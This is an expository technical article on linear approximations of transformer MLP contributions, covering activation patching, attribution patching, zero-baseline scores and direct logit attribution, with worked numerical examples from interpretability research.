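# Linear approximations of MLP contributions: attribution patching and frozen-nonlinearity attribution

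## What an MLP layer computes and how its effect is measured

Linear approximation of MLP contributions is a family of methods for estimating how much a given part of a language model's multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers contributes to a particular output. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. An MLP layer is nonlinear, so changing two of its inputs together generally does not have the same effect as changing each alone and adding the results. Researchers therefore replace the layer with a linear map that approximates it near one prompt, because contributions do add up in a linear map. The approximation is useful to the extent that it predicts the result of actually changing an activation (any intermediate number or vector the model computes) and rerunning the model.

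### The layer and its neurons

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token, and each attention layer and MLP layer adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the initial encoding and all the layer outputs so far. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into logits, which are scores for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials to give the probabilities of the next token. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP layers process each position separately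 and hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

Let $x$ be the vector that an MLP layer receives at one position. An ordinary MLP computes

$$z = W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}, \qquad a = \phi(z), \qquad m = W_{\text{out}}\,a + b_{\text{out}}.$$

Each entry $z_i$ is the pre-activation of one neuron, a weighted sum of the inputs. The activation function $\phi$ acts on each entry separately to give the neuron activation $a_i$. The output matrix maps the neuron activations to a vector $m$ of the stream's size, which the layer adds to the stream. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. This ratio gives GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model still used in much of this research, 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers.

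The only nonlinear part of the layer is $\phi$. The oldest common choice, ReLU, is $\max(0, z)$. GPT-2 uses GELU, which is $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. GELU leaves large positive values almost unchanged, maps large negative ones to almost zero, and curves smoothly in between. It multiplies the input by $\Phi(z)$, which depends on the input. The frozen-gate methods get their linear map by holding that multiplier fixed.

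Most recent open models use a different layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first matrix and the activation function with a product of two projections:

$$g = W_{\text{gate}}\,x, \qquad u = W_{\text{up}}\,x, \qquad a = \phi(g)\odot u, \qquad m = W_{\text{down}}\,a,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. (The names gate, up and down projection are the ones in *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024).) With GELU as $\phi$ the layer is a GeGLU. With Swish, $g\,\sigma(g)$ for the logistic function $\sigma$, it is a SwiGLU. A third matrix costs parameters, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the comparison fair, and the gated versions still predicted held-out text better than ReLU or GELU layers did. Shazeer had no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the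 Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that have adopted SwiGLU. For anyone who wants a linear account this makes matters worse, because a gated neuron is nonlinear twice over. Even if $\phi$ did nothing at all, the product of $g$ and $u$ would still be quadratic in $x$.

An experimenter can intervene on such a layer before the bend, after it, or at the exit: on the pre-activation, the neuron activation or the layer output. The choice matters more than it may seem. Since

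$$m = b_{\text{out}} + \sum_i a_i\, w_i,$$

with $w_i$ the column of the output matrix that belongs to neuron $i$, a new value for one neuron activation shifts the layer's output by exactly the change in $a_i$ times $w_i$. Nothing inside the layer needs approximating, and whatever error a linear estimate makes must arise further downstream. At the pre-activation the estimate has to get across $\phi$ as well. In an ordinary MLP, giving neuron $i$ a new $z_i$ or giving it the matching $a_i$ produces the same altered model, yet linear estimates made at those two sites can disagree. In a gated MLP even the altered models differ, because a new $g_i$ leaves the old $u_i$ in place.

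The model also normalizes the stream before each attention and MLP layer, and once more before the unembedding. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduced RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Normalization is a second nonlinearity because the divisor depends on the whole stream, so changing any part of the stream rescales the rest.

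### Swapping one activation

Activation patching is the standard way to find out what a component does for a given output, and its standard test case is a small grammatical task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 unfinished sentences in which two named people go somewhere and one then gives something to the other. The model should complete each sentence with the recipient's name, which is the indirect object. More recently, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, built 100 prompt pairs from this task to compare estimation methods on eight models, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) includes it among its tasks.

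Patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses this pair:

- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" (answer: Mary)
- "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to" (answer: John)

It also needs a metric, a single number that summarises the behaviour. Here the metric is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This equals the difference in their log-probabilities, because log-softmax subtracts the same amount from both logits. Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name across 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

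Suppose the first prompt supplies the base run, which the experiment alters, and the second prompt supplies the source run.

1. Run the model on the source prompt and store its activations.
2. Run the model on the base prompt and note the metric.
3. Pick one activation, for instance the output of the sixth MLP layer at the last token. Run the base prompt again, and when the computation reaches that point, overwrite the activation with its stored source value. Every later layer recomputes its output from the altered stream.
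4. Subtract the base metric from the new one.

The result is the measured effect of that activation. In the notation of Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, lightly adapted, the effect of a component $n$ is

$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x_{\text{base}} \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{source}})))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x_{\text{base}})\big),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $\mathcal{L}$ the metric, and "do" marks the overwriting.

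If the logit difference is 3.5 in the base run and 1.5 after the patch, the measured effect is −2. A patch that carried over everything relevant would bring the logit difference to its value in the source run, about −3.5, for an effect of −7. Nanda points out that a patch can score half of this full effect just by breaking the model so that it no longer prefers either name, because the logit difference then falls to zero.

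The choice of prompt pair also determines what the experiment can detect. The two prompts are identical up to the second mention of a name, and GPT-2's attention is causal, so activations at earlier positions are the same in both runs and patching them has no effect. Components that detect English text, or that predict a name should come next, behave much the same on both prompts, so patching them has little effect. A different source prompt would isolate something else. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) list several for this sentence in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. For example, replacing a name with a third one locates where the model stores the value of the name rather than its grammatical role.

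Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than other metrics, mainly because it is nearly a linear function of the final residual stream. Probability is not linear in this way, so a component that adds 2 to the answer's logit may raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Some papers use other metrics. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses the log-probability of the correct answer. Effects measured in different units cannot be compared directly.

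Papers use different names for the two runs. Kramár and colleagues alter a "clean" run with activations from a "noise" prompt, while Nanda patches clean activations into a "corrupted" run. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues call the runs "original" and "patch". In *PatchLens* (2026), the "source" prompt supplies the activation and the "target" prompt receives it, but *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) patches activations from the target prompt into the source prompt. The terms "base run", for the run that is altered, and "source run", for the run that supplies the new value, don't depend on which prompt is clean. Whatever the names, swapping which prompt is the base can change the measured effects considerably, as a single neuron is enough to show.

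### Why a linear account is wanted, and why none is uniquely right

Activation patching is a direct intervention, but it requires one forward pass for every activation tested. This is practical for twelve MLP layers but not for individual neurons. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from DeepMind, and each would need its own run for every prompt pair. The smaller GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, would still need about 31 million runs for a 100-token prompt. Attribution patching, which multiplies activation differences by gradients, estimates all of these effects with two forward passes and one backward pass for each prompt pair.

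Linear approximations are useful because they are fast and because their attributions add up. As Nanda stresses, an MLP layer's contribution in a linear account is the sum of its neurons' contributions, and a neuron's contribution across the prompt is the sum over positions. Measured effects don't generally add up this way. Wang and colleagues knocked out GPT-2 small's MLP layers on the indirect-object task by replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences that used three unrelated names. Knocking out any single layer other than the first did little harm. Knocking out all the layers after the first together reduced the logit difference to −1.1 and left the model unable to do the task, which adding up the separate results would not have predicted.

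One ReLU neuron with two inputs shows why. Let its activation be $a = \max(0,\; x_1 + 2x_2 - 1)$. In the base run both inputs are 0 and the neuron is off, so $a = 0$. In the source run both are 1 and $a = 2$. Here are five reasonable ways to measure how much of the change of 2 is due to each input.

| Method | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch each input alone into the base run | 0 | 1 | 1 |
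| Start from the source run and take each input away alone | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Slope at the base point times the change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |

The first two rows are both activation patching, with the roles of the runs exchanged. Measured from the base side, $x_1$ has no effect because on its own it only brings the neuron to its threshold, but measured from the source side it accounts for half of the output. The slope at the base point is zero because the neuron is off there. The last two methods do account for the whole change, but they divide it differently between the inputs. The Shapley value switches the inputs on one after the other and averages each input's effect over all orders. Integrated gradients moves both inputs together along a straight line and averages the slope along the way.

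This follows from a more general result. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) shows when a few modest requirements, such as that the shares sum to the total change and that an irrelevant input gets nothing, leave only one possible division. They are enough when the function is a sum of separate functions of each input, the simplest case being a linear function. With a few further requirements, the division is also unique for functions built from products of different inputs. Outside that class, the continuous and step-by-step versions of the Shapley idea, which are the last two rows of the table, can give different divisions. An MLP neuron falls outside the class because it applies an activation function to a weighted sum of inputs.

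In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) split any such function into parts that belong to single inputs and parts that belong jointly to groups of inputs. Attribution methods differ only in how they divide the joint parts. For the term $x_1^2 x_2$, as both inputs go from zero to one, the Shapley value gives each input half, while integrated gradients gives two thirds to $x_1$ because of its exponent. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conclude that the right rule depends on what the attribution is for. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that even the Shapley value gives several different answers for one model, depending on how one sets up the game.

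Elhage and colleagues met the same problem in practice. An attention head becomes linear once its attention pattern is held fixed, so they could multiply the matrices of successive heads together and study the product. Because of the GELU, they wrote, "we can't linearize through MLP layers as we did attention layers." Later researchers linearize MLP layers anyway, one prompt at a time, and have to choose a slope for each neuron without a theorem that determines the choice. They can still test a linear estimate of the effect of patching $x_1$ alone by making that patch, rerunning the model and comparing the result with the estimate. No experiment can determine whether the true share of $x_1$ was 0.5 or 0.67.

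## Attribution patching: activation difference times gradient

Attribution patching uses the most direct choice of slope, the gradient of the metric in the base run. Nanda introduced the method under this name in a write-up of work done at Anthropic in early 2022, but the formula is older. Kramár and colleagues point to papers from 2016 and 2017 that used something similar to find parts of neural networks they could prune, or delete, with little harm to performance.

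### The Taylor expansion

Pick one activation $a$ in the base run, either a single number or a vector. If the base prompt stays the same and only $a$ changes, with later layers recomputing their outputs, then the metric is a function of $a$ alone. Call it $\mathcal{L}(a)$. Let a prime mark values from the source run, so that the patch moves the activation by $\delta = a' - a$. Taylor's theorem then expands the measured effect around the base value:

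$$\mathcal{L}(a+\delta) - \mathcal{L}(a) = \delta\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \dots$$

The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the metric and describes how the gradient itself changes as $a$ moves. Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops the rest:

$$\hat{I}(a) = (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}\Big|_{\text{base}}.$$

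Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, identify the Hessian term as the main part of the error. When the activation is a single number, the metric can be plotted as a curve against it. Patching changes the activation by $\delta$, and the estimate follows the tangent line while the true effect follows the curve. If the curve is a straight line, the estimate is exact for any $\delta$.

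Attribution patching needs a metric whose gradient is nonzero at the unpatched run. Some researchers measure a patch's effect by the KL divergence between the model's output distributions with and without it, which is zero when nothing has changed and never negative. The unpatched run is therefore a minimum, where the gradient is zero, so attribution patching would give every component a score of zero, whatever its real effect. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) avoids this problem by using task-specific metrics such as the logit difference.

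### Why three passes are enough

The two forward passes and the backward pass fit together as follows.

1. Run the model on the source prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the base prompt, store the activations and compute the metric.
3. Run backpropagation from the metric through the base run and store the gradient at every activation.
4. For each activation, multiply the difference by the gradient entry by entry and add up the products.

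Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, works backwards from the output because the gradient at each layer depends on the gradient at the layer after it. In the process, it computes the gradient with respect to every activation in the model. Attribution patching uses these gradients instead of the weight gradients used in training.

It may seem odd that thousands of separate experiments can share one gradient computation. The notation of Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, makes the reason plain. Let $F(t)$ be the metric when each component $i$ receives an additional shift $t_i\delta_i$, and let $v_i$ be the vector with a 1 in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Then

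$$\text{measured effect} = F(v_i) - F(0), \qquad \text{estimate} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial t_i}(0).$$

Measuring the effects of $N$ components requires evaluating $F$ at $N$ different points, with a separate run for each. The estimates are the $N$ partial derivatives of $F$ at a single point, the unaltered base run, so one backward pass computes them all.

Nanda estimates the compute saved on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers with 25 attention heads each. On a prompt of 100 tokens, patching every head at every position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. The total is equivalent to about four forward passes, which reduces the compute by a factor of 30,000. By the same arithmetic, the factor for the model's MLP neurons is nearly 8 million. Nanda admits that the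 comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible experimenter would first patch each head at all positions together, then go position by position only for the heads that mattered.

With many prompt pairs, the scores also need averaging. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values first, because a neuron that raises the metric on one prompt and lowers it on another could otherwise average near zero. The average then no longer shows the direction of the effect.

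### The chain rule at each MLP site

For an MLP layer, everything the estimate assumes about the later layers is in one vector, the gradient at the layer's output:

$$q = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m}.$$

The layer adds $m$ to the residual stream, so $q$ is also the gradient at the stream just after the layer. The estimate for patching the layer's output is

$$\hat{I}(m) = q\cdot(m' - m).$$

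For a single neuron activation, recall that neuron $i$ contributes $a_i w_i$ to the output, where $w_i$ is its column of the output matrix. The chain rule gives a gradient of $w_i\cdot q$, and hence

$$\hat{I}(a_i) = (a_i' - a_i)\,(w_i\cdot q).$$

$a_i$ and $a_i'$ are the neuron's actual activations in the two runs, so the estimate approximates only how the later layers respond to the change.

The pre-activation adds a factor:

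$$\hat{I}(z_i) = (z_i' - z_i)\,\phi'(z_i)\,(w_i\cdot q).$$

Here the change in $z_i$ times the derivative of the activation function at the base point approximates the true change in $a_i$. In an ordinary MLP, both formulas estimate the same measured effect. The neuron activation is usually the better site, and Kramár and colleagues choose it because it makes the metric a more linear function of the patched value.

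The gradient at the layer input $x$ collects the contributions of all the neurons:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x} = W_{\text{in}}^{\top}\big(\phi'(z)\odot W_{\text{out}}^{\top}q\big), \qquad \hat{I}(x) = (x'-x)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x} = \sum_i \hat{I}(z_i).$$

(This is the gradient through the MLP only. The residual stream also carries its contents past the layer, and patching $x$ does not change that path.) The last step holds because $W_{\text{in}}(x'-x)$ is exactly $z'-z$. So the score of the layer's input is the sum of its pre-activation scores, while the score of its output is the sum of its neuron activation scores. These two totals generally differ, even though patching in the layer's source input and patching in its source output are the same intervention.

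In a gated MLP the formula for the neuron activation stays the same, with $w_i$ taken from the down projection. Further back there are two routes, one through the gate and one through the up projection:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial g_i} = \phi'(g_i)\,u_i\,(w_i\cdot q), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u_i} = \phi(g_i)\,(w_i\cdot q).$$

Each derivative treats the other factor as a constant. Suppose $\phi$ is the identity and $g_i$ and $u_i$ both go from 1 to 2. The product goes from 1 to 4, a change of 3, but the estimates for the two routes add up to only 2.

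Attribution patching can also score a connection between two components. Syed and colleagues estimate how much an earlier component affects the metric through a particular later component by multiplying the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later one's input. That input is the sum of all the earlier outputs, so the gradient is the same for every term, and one backward pass is again enough to score all the connections. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of methods for finding circuits, likewise uses the gradient at a component's own output to score the component and the gradient at the later component's input to score a connection.

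### Two neurons in numbers

For example, suppose a ReLU layer with two neurons writes a single number, $m = a_1 + 2a_2$, to the residual stream, and the rest of the model computes the metric $\mathcal{L} = m^2/10$ from it. In the base run, the pre-activations are 3 and 1, so the activations are also 3 and 1, and $m = 5$. In the source run, the pre-activations are −1 and 2, so the activations are 0 and 2, and $m = 4$. The gradient at the layer's output in the base run is $q = m/5 = 1$.

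| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum of the two | Both patched together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate at the neuron activation | −3 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Estimate at the pre-activation | −4 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Measured effect | −2.1 | 2.4 | 0.3 | −0.9 |

Neuron 1 drops from 3 to 0, which gives an estimate of −3 at the neuron activation. The estimate at the pre-activation is −4 because the tangent continues down to −1, while the ReLU outputs 0. Neuron 2 stays on the straight part of the ReLU, so its estimate is the same at both sites. The remaining errors come from the later layers. The metric curves upwards, so the tangent overestimates how much it falls when $m$ decreases and underestimates how much it rises when $m$ increases.

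The measured effects of the two patches add up to 0.3, but patching both neurons at once lowers the metric by 0.9. The difference of −1.2 is the interaction, which in the Taylor expansion is the Hessian's cross term for the two neurons. Zhang and Wang note that joint patches introduce such terms and that single-component scores omit them. In this example, the sum of the two rough estimates is closer to the joint effect than the sum of the two exact measurements, because the two changes nearly cancel and $m$ moves only from 5 to 4. This would not happen with every pair of neurons.

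### What adds up and what does not

Within a layer, the estimates are additive over neurons and positions. Nanda's code multiplies the activation difference by the gradient for every entry of every activation, then sums the results over the entries that make up the component of interest. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove more generally that if a state is split into orthogonal parts, the effects of the parts sum, to first order, to the effect of the whole.

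A part can have a larger effect than the whole. Neuron 1 has a score of −3, but the layer's score is only −1 because neuron 2 partly offsets it. The 300% ratio is therefore not a meaningful measure of neuron 1's responsibility. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that a single direction in the final residual stream, trained to produce the source prompt's answer, moved the metric three times as far as replacing the entire input did. They attribute most such excesses to the training objective, which rewards larger effects, rather than to the model's normal behavior.

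Additivity also doesn't determine which parts to use, because the scores of the output vector $m$'s coordinates add up to the same total as the neurons' scores. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found that neuron activations give much smaller circuits. They suggest this is because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a significance that the output coordinates lack.

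Scores from different layers don't add up to the effect of patching those layers together, even when the model is linear and each score is exact. Suppose one layer writes $m_1$, a later layer reads it and writes $m_2 = 2m_1$, and the metric is $m_1 + m_2$. Let $m_1$ be 0 in the base run and 1 in the source run. Patching $m_1$ alone raises the metric by 3, of which 2 comes through the later layer. Patching $m_2$ alone raises it by 2. The scores sum to 5 because they count the effect through the later layer twice. Patching both raises the metric by only 3, because $m_2$ is already set to its source value and the patch to $m_1$ can't change it.

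In terms of the function $F$, the sum of 5 is the effect of adding a shift of 2 to whatever the later layer computes from the patched $m_1$. The shift brings $m_2$ to 4, a value it has in neither run, and few people want to know its effect.

The double counting can get much worse. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that replacing the residual stream at every position after any one layer reproduces the full difference between the prompts, since nothing else carries information forward. In a twelve-layer model, adding up these twelve effects would count the same difference twelve times. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem for neurons in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. If the gradient flows through later MLP layers, an early neuron and the later neuron that passes on its signal can both be credited with the same effect. The scores are still useful for ranking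 neurons from all layers, but they aren't shares of a total.

### A second prompt or zero

So far the estimate has compared an activation with its value on another prompt. A common alternative drops the second prompt and compares it with zero:

$$\text{contrast: } (a_i' - a_i)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_i}, \qquad \text{zero baseline: } a_i\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_i}.$$

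The zero-baseline score, often called gradient times activation, estimates how far the metric would fall if the neuron's activation were zero. (Strictly, the estimated effect of zeroing has the opposite sign. Researchers usually leave out the minus so that a positive score means the neuron supports the answer.)

The two scores can correspond to opposite changes in the metric for the same neuron. In the example above, neuron 2 has an activation of 1 and a gradient of 2, so zeroing it should lower the metric by about 2 (the true drop is 1.6). Patching in its source value raises the metric, because the neuron is more active on the source prompt. The results differ because the contrast score estimates a neuron's contribution to the difference between two prompts, while the zero-baseline score estimates its contribution to the metric on one prompt. A neuron that responds equally to both prompts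 therefore has a contrast score of zero, even if the model could not produce the answer without it.

The choice of baseline depends partly on the available data. Nanda applied the zero baseline to attention patterns and liked that it works on any text, without a matching prompt. However, it doesn't control for the rest of the computation, so the scores also include components that only determine that a name should come next. Arora and colleagues make a similar case for MLP neurons, pointing out that for many interesting behaviours, researchers have no hypothesis from which to build prompt pairs.

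Yao and colleagues use the zero baseline even though they have pairs, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". They multiply each neuron's activation by the gradient of the log-probability difference between the two verb forms, computed through a copy of the model with frozen nonlinearities. They keep the sign of the product because they are looking for neurons that favour the correct verb.

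Interpreting one score as the other is a mistake. *FlyHack* (2026) tests how much this matters in a vision model whose wiring follows a connectome, a map of an animal's neural connections. The study compared first-order attribution scores for connections with the measured effects of replacing each connection's signal by its average. Scores that used the same average as their baseline had a rank correlation of 0.872 with the measured effects, while scores with a zero baseline had a correlation of only 0.126. When the signal was instead replaced by the one from a contrasting input, the corresponding correlations were 0.813 and 0.279. A fly-inspired vision model is quite different from a language model, but the mismatch comes from how the two scores are calculated, so there is little reason to expect language models to avoid it.

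### Why a patch might count as a small change

A linear approximation is reliable only near the point where the gradient is taken, and the source value may be far from that point. Nanda defends the method by arguing that a well-designed patch is a small, local change.

1. On any prompt a model runs many circuits at once, meaning groups of components that each carry out some sub-task.
2. If the two prompts differ in one detail, most of these circuits do the same thing in both runs. The activations then differ mainly in what bears on that detail.
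3. Patching a single head or neuron carries over only part of this difference, which is small compared with everything else in the residual stream.
4. The nonlinear parts of a transformer are each close to linear over a small enough range.
5. A linear approximation at the base run should therefore give about the same result as the patch.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the size of the component. The model normalizes the residual stream before each layer, so the effect of a change depends on its size relative to the rest of the stream. A vector from one head or neuron is usually almost orthogonal to the whole stream because the space has so many dimensions, so normalization acts nearly as a fixed scaling when that vector changes. That approximation can fail when the entire stream is patched, since the new vector may share little with the old one. In Nanda's own test on GPT-2 small,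 the estimates were poor for whole residual streams and for the first MLP layer, but good for the other layers' outputs. Nanda suspects that the first MLP layer works as an extension of the token embedding. Tokens are discrete, so there is no particular reason to expect the metric to change linearly between one token's vector and another's.

The fourth premise looks weakest for MLPs. A change that is small compared with the whole residual stream may still be large for a particular neuron if it moves the neuron's pre-activation across the bend in its activation function. A neuron on a flat stretch of that function has a gradient near zero, even if the full patch would change its output a lot. Nanda therefore expects attribution patching to do badly on circuits where a few MLP layers matter a lot, and thinks it may fail altogether for neurons. It should work best on components near the end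 of a circuit, where little nonlinear computation remains.

Another objection is that a component may need two inputs at once, as a logical AND does, while a linear estimate considers one change at a time. Nanda replies that activation patching has the same limitation, because swapping either input alone does nothing, and that more generally attribution patching "mostly breaks in the contexts where activation patching also breaks." This seems right for the AND case but not for flat stretches, where activation patching detects the change and the gradient misses it.

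Nanda presents the method only as a way to generate hypotheses, which other experiments then have to confirm. For that purpose, missing an important component is worse than scoring a component too high. Actually patching a component takes one forward pass and will reveal whether its score was too high, but nobody will think to check an important component that scores near zero.

Most later work uses the scores to choose which components to test with real interventions. Kramár and colleagues patch components one by one, starting with the largest estimate. Syed and colleagues use the estimates to discard most of a model's connections, then search the rest with a slower method based on real patches. In their agreement study, Yao and colleagues rank the neurons at the subject of the sentence and look for the fewest, counting from the top of the list, that together pass two tests. Replacing these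 neurons' activations with averages must remove at least half of the model's preference for the correct verb, and swapping in their values from the other sentence must move the preference at least halfway to the other verb. At one point in the training of Pythia-1B, a 16-layer model, 21 neurons were enough.

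## Direct logit attribution: reading an MLP's write to the output

Attribution patching estimates how all the later layers respond to a change, while direct logit attribution uses a simpler linear map that leaves those layers out. It takes the vector that a component adds to the residual stream at the last token and converts it straight into logits, as if the stream carried it unchanged to the unembedding. The method needs only one forward pass, with no second prompt or gradient.

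### The definition and an example

Let $r$ be the final residual stream at the last token, $u_A$ and $u_B$ the unembedding vectors of the two answers, $\gamma$ the learned gain that the final normalization applies to each coordinate, and $\sigma$ its divisor. Then, up to a constant, the logit difference is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{d\cdot r}{\sigma}, \qquad d = \gamma\odot(u_A-u_B).$$

(With LayerNorm, subtracting the mean of $d$ from $d$ has the same effect as subtracting the stream's mean.) With $\sigma$ held at its base-run value, the metric is linear in $r$, and since $r$ is a sum of writes, each component has its own share:

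$$\text{DLA}(m) = \frac{m\cdot d}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{DLA}(a_i) = a_i\,\frac{w_i\cdot d}{\sigma}.$$

Both formulas also hold for gated MLPs. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) uses the neuron formula for a single token, replacing $u_B$ with the average unembedding vector. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) applies the same fixed-scale approximation to whole attention and MLP layers. *reward-lens* (2026) adapts the method to reward models, which score a text with a single number, by using the model's readout vector as $d$.

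For example, suppose the stream has two coordinates, the model uses RMSNorm, and $d = (2.5,\,0)$. The last MLP layer has two neurons and no bias.

| Component | Write to the stream | Direct logit attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 3 × (1, −1) = (3, −3) | 1.5 |
| Neuron 2 | 2 × (−0.5, 1) = (−1, 2) | −0.5 |
| Everything earlier | (5, 2) | 2.5 |
| Final stream | (7, 1) | 3.5 |

The root mean square of (7, 1) is 5, so neuron 1 contributes 3 × 2.5 / 5 = 1.5. The contributions add up exactly to the model's logit difference. Real models also have bias terms, which can affect this difference. Nanda notes that on the prompt about John and Mary, the final LayerNorm's bias favours "John" by about 1 logit, a third of the total logit difference.

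### Removing a write changes the divisor

An exact decomposition of the base run does not predict the effect of removing one of its parts. In the example, removing neuron 1 lowers the logit difference by 1.0, from 3.5 to 2.5, although the neuron's attributed contribution is 1.5. The two differ because removing the neuron changes the stream to (4, 4), which lowers its root mean square from 5 to 4 and so scales up the remaining contributions.

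Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the general formula. If $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ is the change in direct logit attribution and $\sigma'$ the new divisor, then with no later layers in the way

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = \Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\Big)\mathcal{L} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta_{\text{direct}}.$$

In the example, this is 0.875 − 1.875 = −1.0. A smaller divisor amplifies everything left in the stream, including the parts that already favoured the answer.

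Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 text sequences. They subtracted each head's output from the final stream, normalized again, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct logit attribution. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average true change. After fine-tuning the model to work without LayerNorm, they found no discrepancy, as the algebra requires. The 49% figure may not hold for other metrics, because the rescaling error grows with the metric's starting value, and a logit difference is often smaller than a single logit.

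For some MLP neurons, the formula misses nearly all of their effect on the output. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) studies entropy neurons, which write mostly in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, so their direct logit attribution is close to zero for any pair of tokens. Their writes still increase the divisor, which shrinks all the logit differences together and makes the model less confident but barely changes the ranking of tokens. According to *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), one way to find such neurons is to look for those whose direct writes to the logits vary least across the vocabulary. Baroni and colleagues identified three in GPT-2 Medium's last layer and replaced their activations with averages. This increased the original model's prediction error but had no effect on the version without LayerNorm.

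### Direct, indirect and total effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses terms from causal inference to describe what direct logit attribution includes. The total effect of replacing a component's output is what activation patching measures. The direct effect is the change when later components keep their base-run outputs, and the indirect effect is the change that comes through those components.

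With the divisor fixed, the direct effect of replacing $m$ with $m'$ is $(m'-m)\cdot d/\sigma$, the difference between two direct logit attributions. If the replacement is zero, it is just $-\text{DLA}(m)$. The total effect adds the later components' responses:

$$\text{total effect} = \frac{(m'-m)\cdot d}{\sigma} + \sum_{\text{later } k}\frac{(m_k'-m_k)\cdot d}{\sigma},$$

where $m_k'$ is what component $k$ writes at the last token in the patched run. This equation is exact, but using it requires actually running the patched model to find each $m_k'$. Direct logit attribution can therefore account for a measured effect afterwards without being able to predict it.

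An MLP can have a large total effect and no direct effect. On the John and Mary prompt, an MLP's output at the second mention of a name can influence the answer only if an attention head moves information from there to the last token. Even at the last token, the MLP's output may serve as input to a later head. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) points out that one should then multiply the output by that head's matrices before applying the unembedding. Without this step, the analysis picks up a side effect of the write and can produce an "illusory" interpretation. If the MLP's role is to control which tokens a later head attends to, the words its output seems to promote may be unrelated to its function.

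Heimersheim and Nanda describe a related ambiguity. Component A may affect the output through a later component B, or it may affect the output directly while B reads A's write and amplifies or cancels it. Ordinary activation patching gives the same result in both cases. Path patching, which lets a replacement reach only one chosen later component, can distinguish the two cases.

### When it equals attribution patching

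After the last MLP layer, only the final normalization and the unembedding remain. If the divisor is frozen, the gradient at this layer's output is

$$q = \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial m} = \frac{d}{\sigma}.$$

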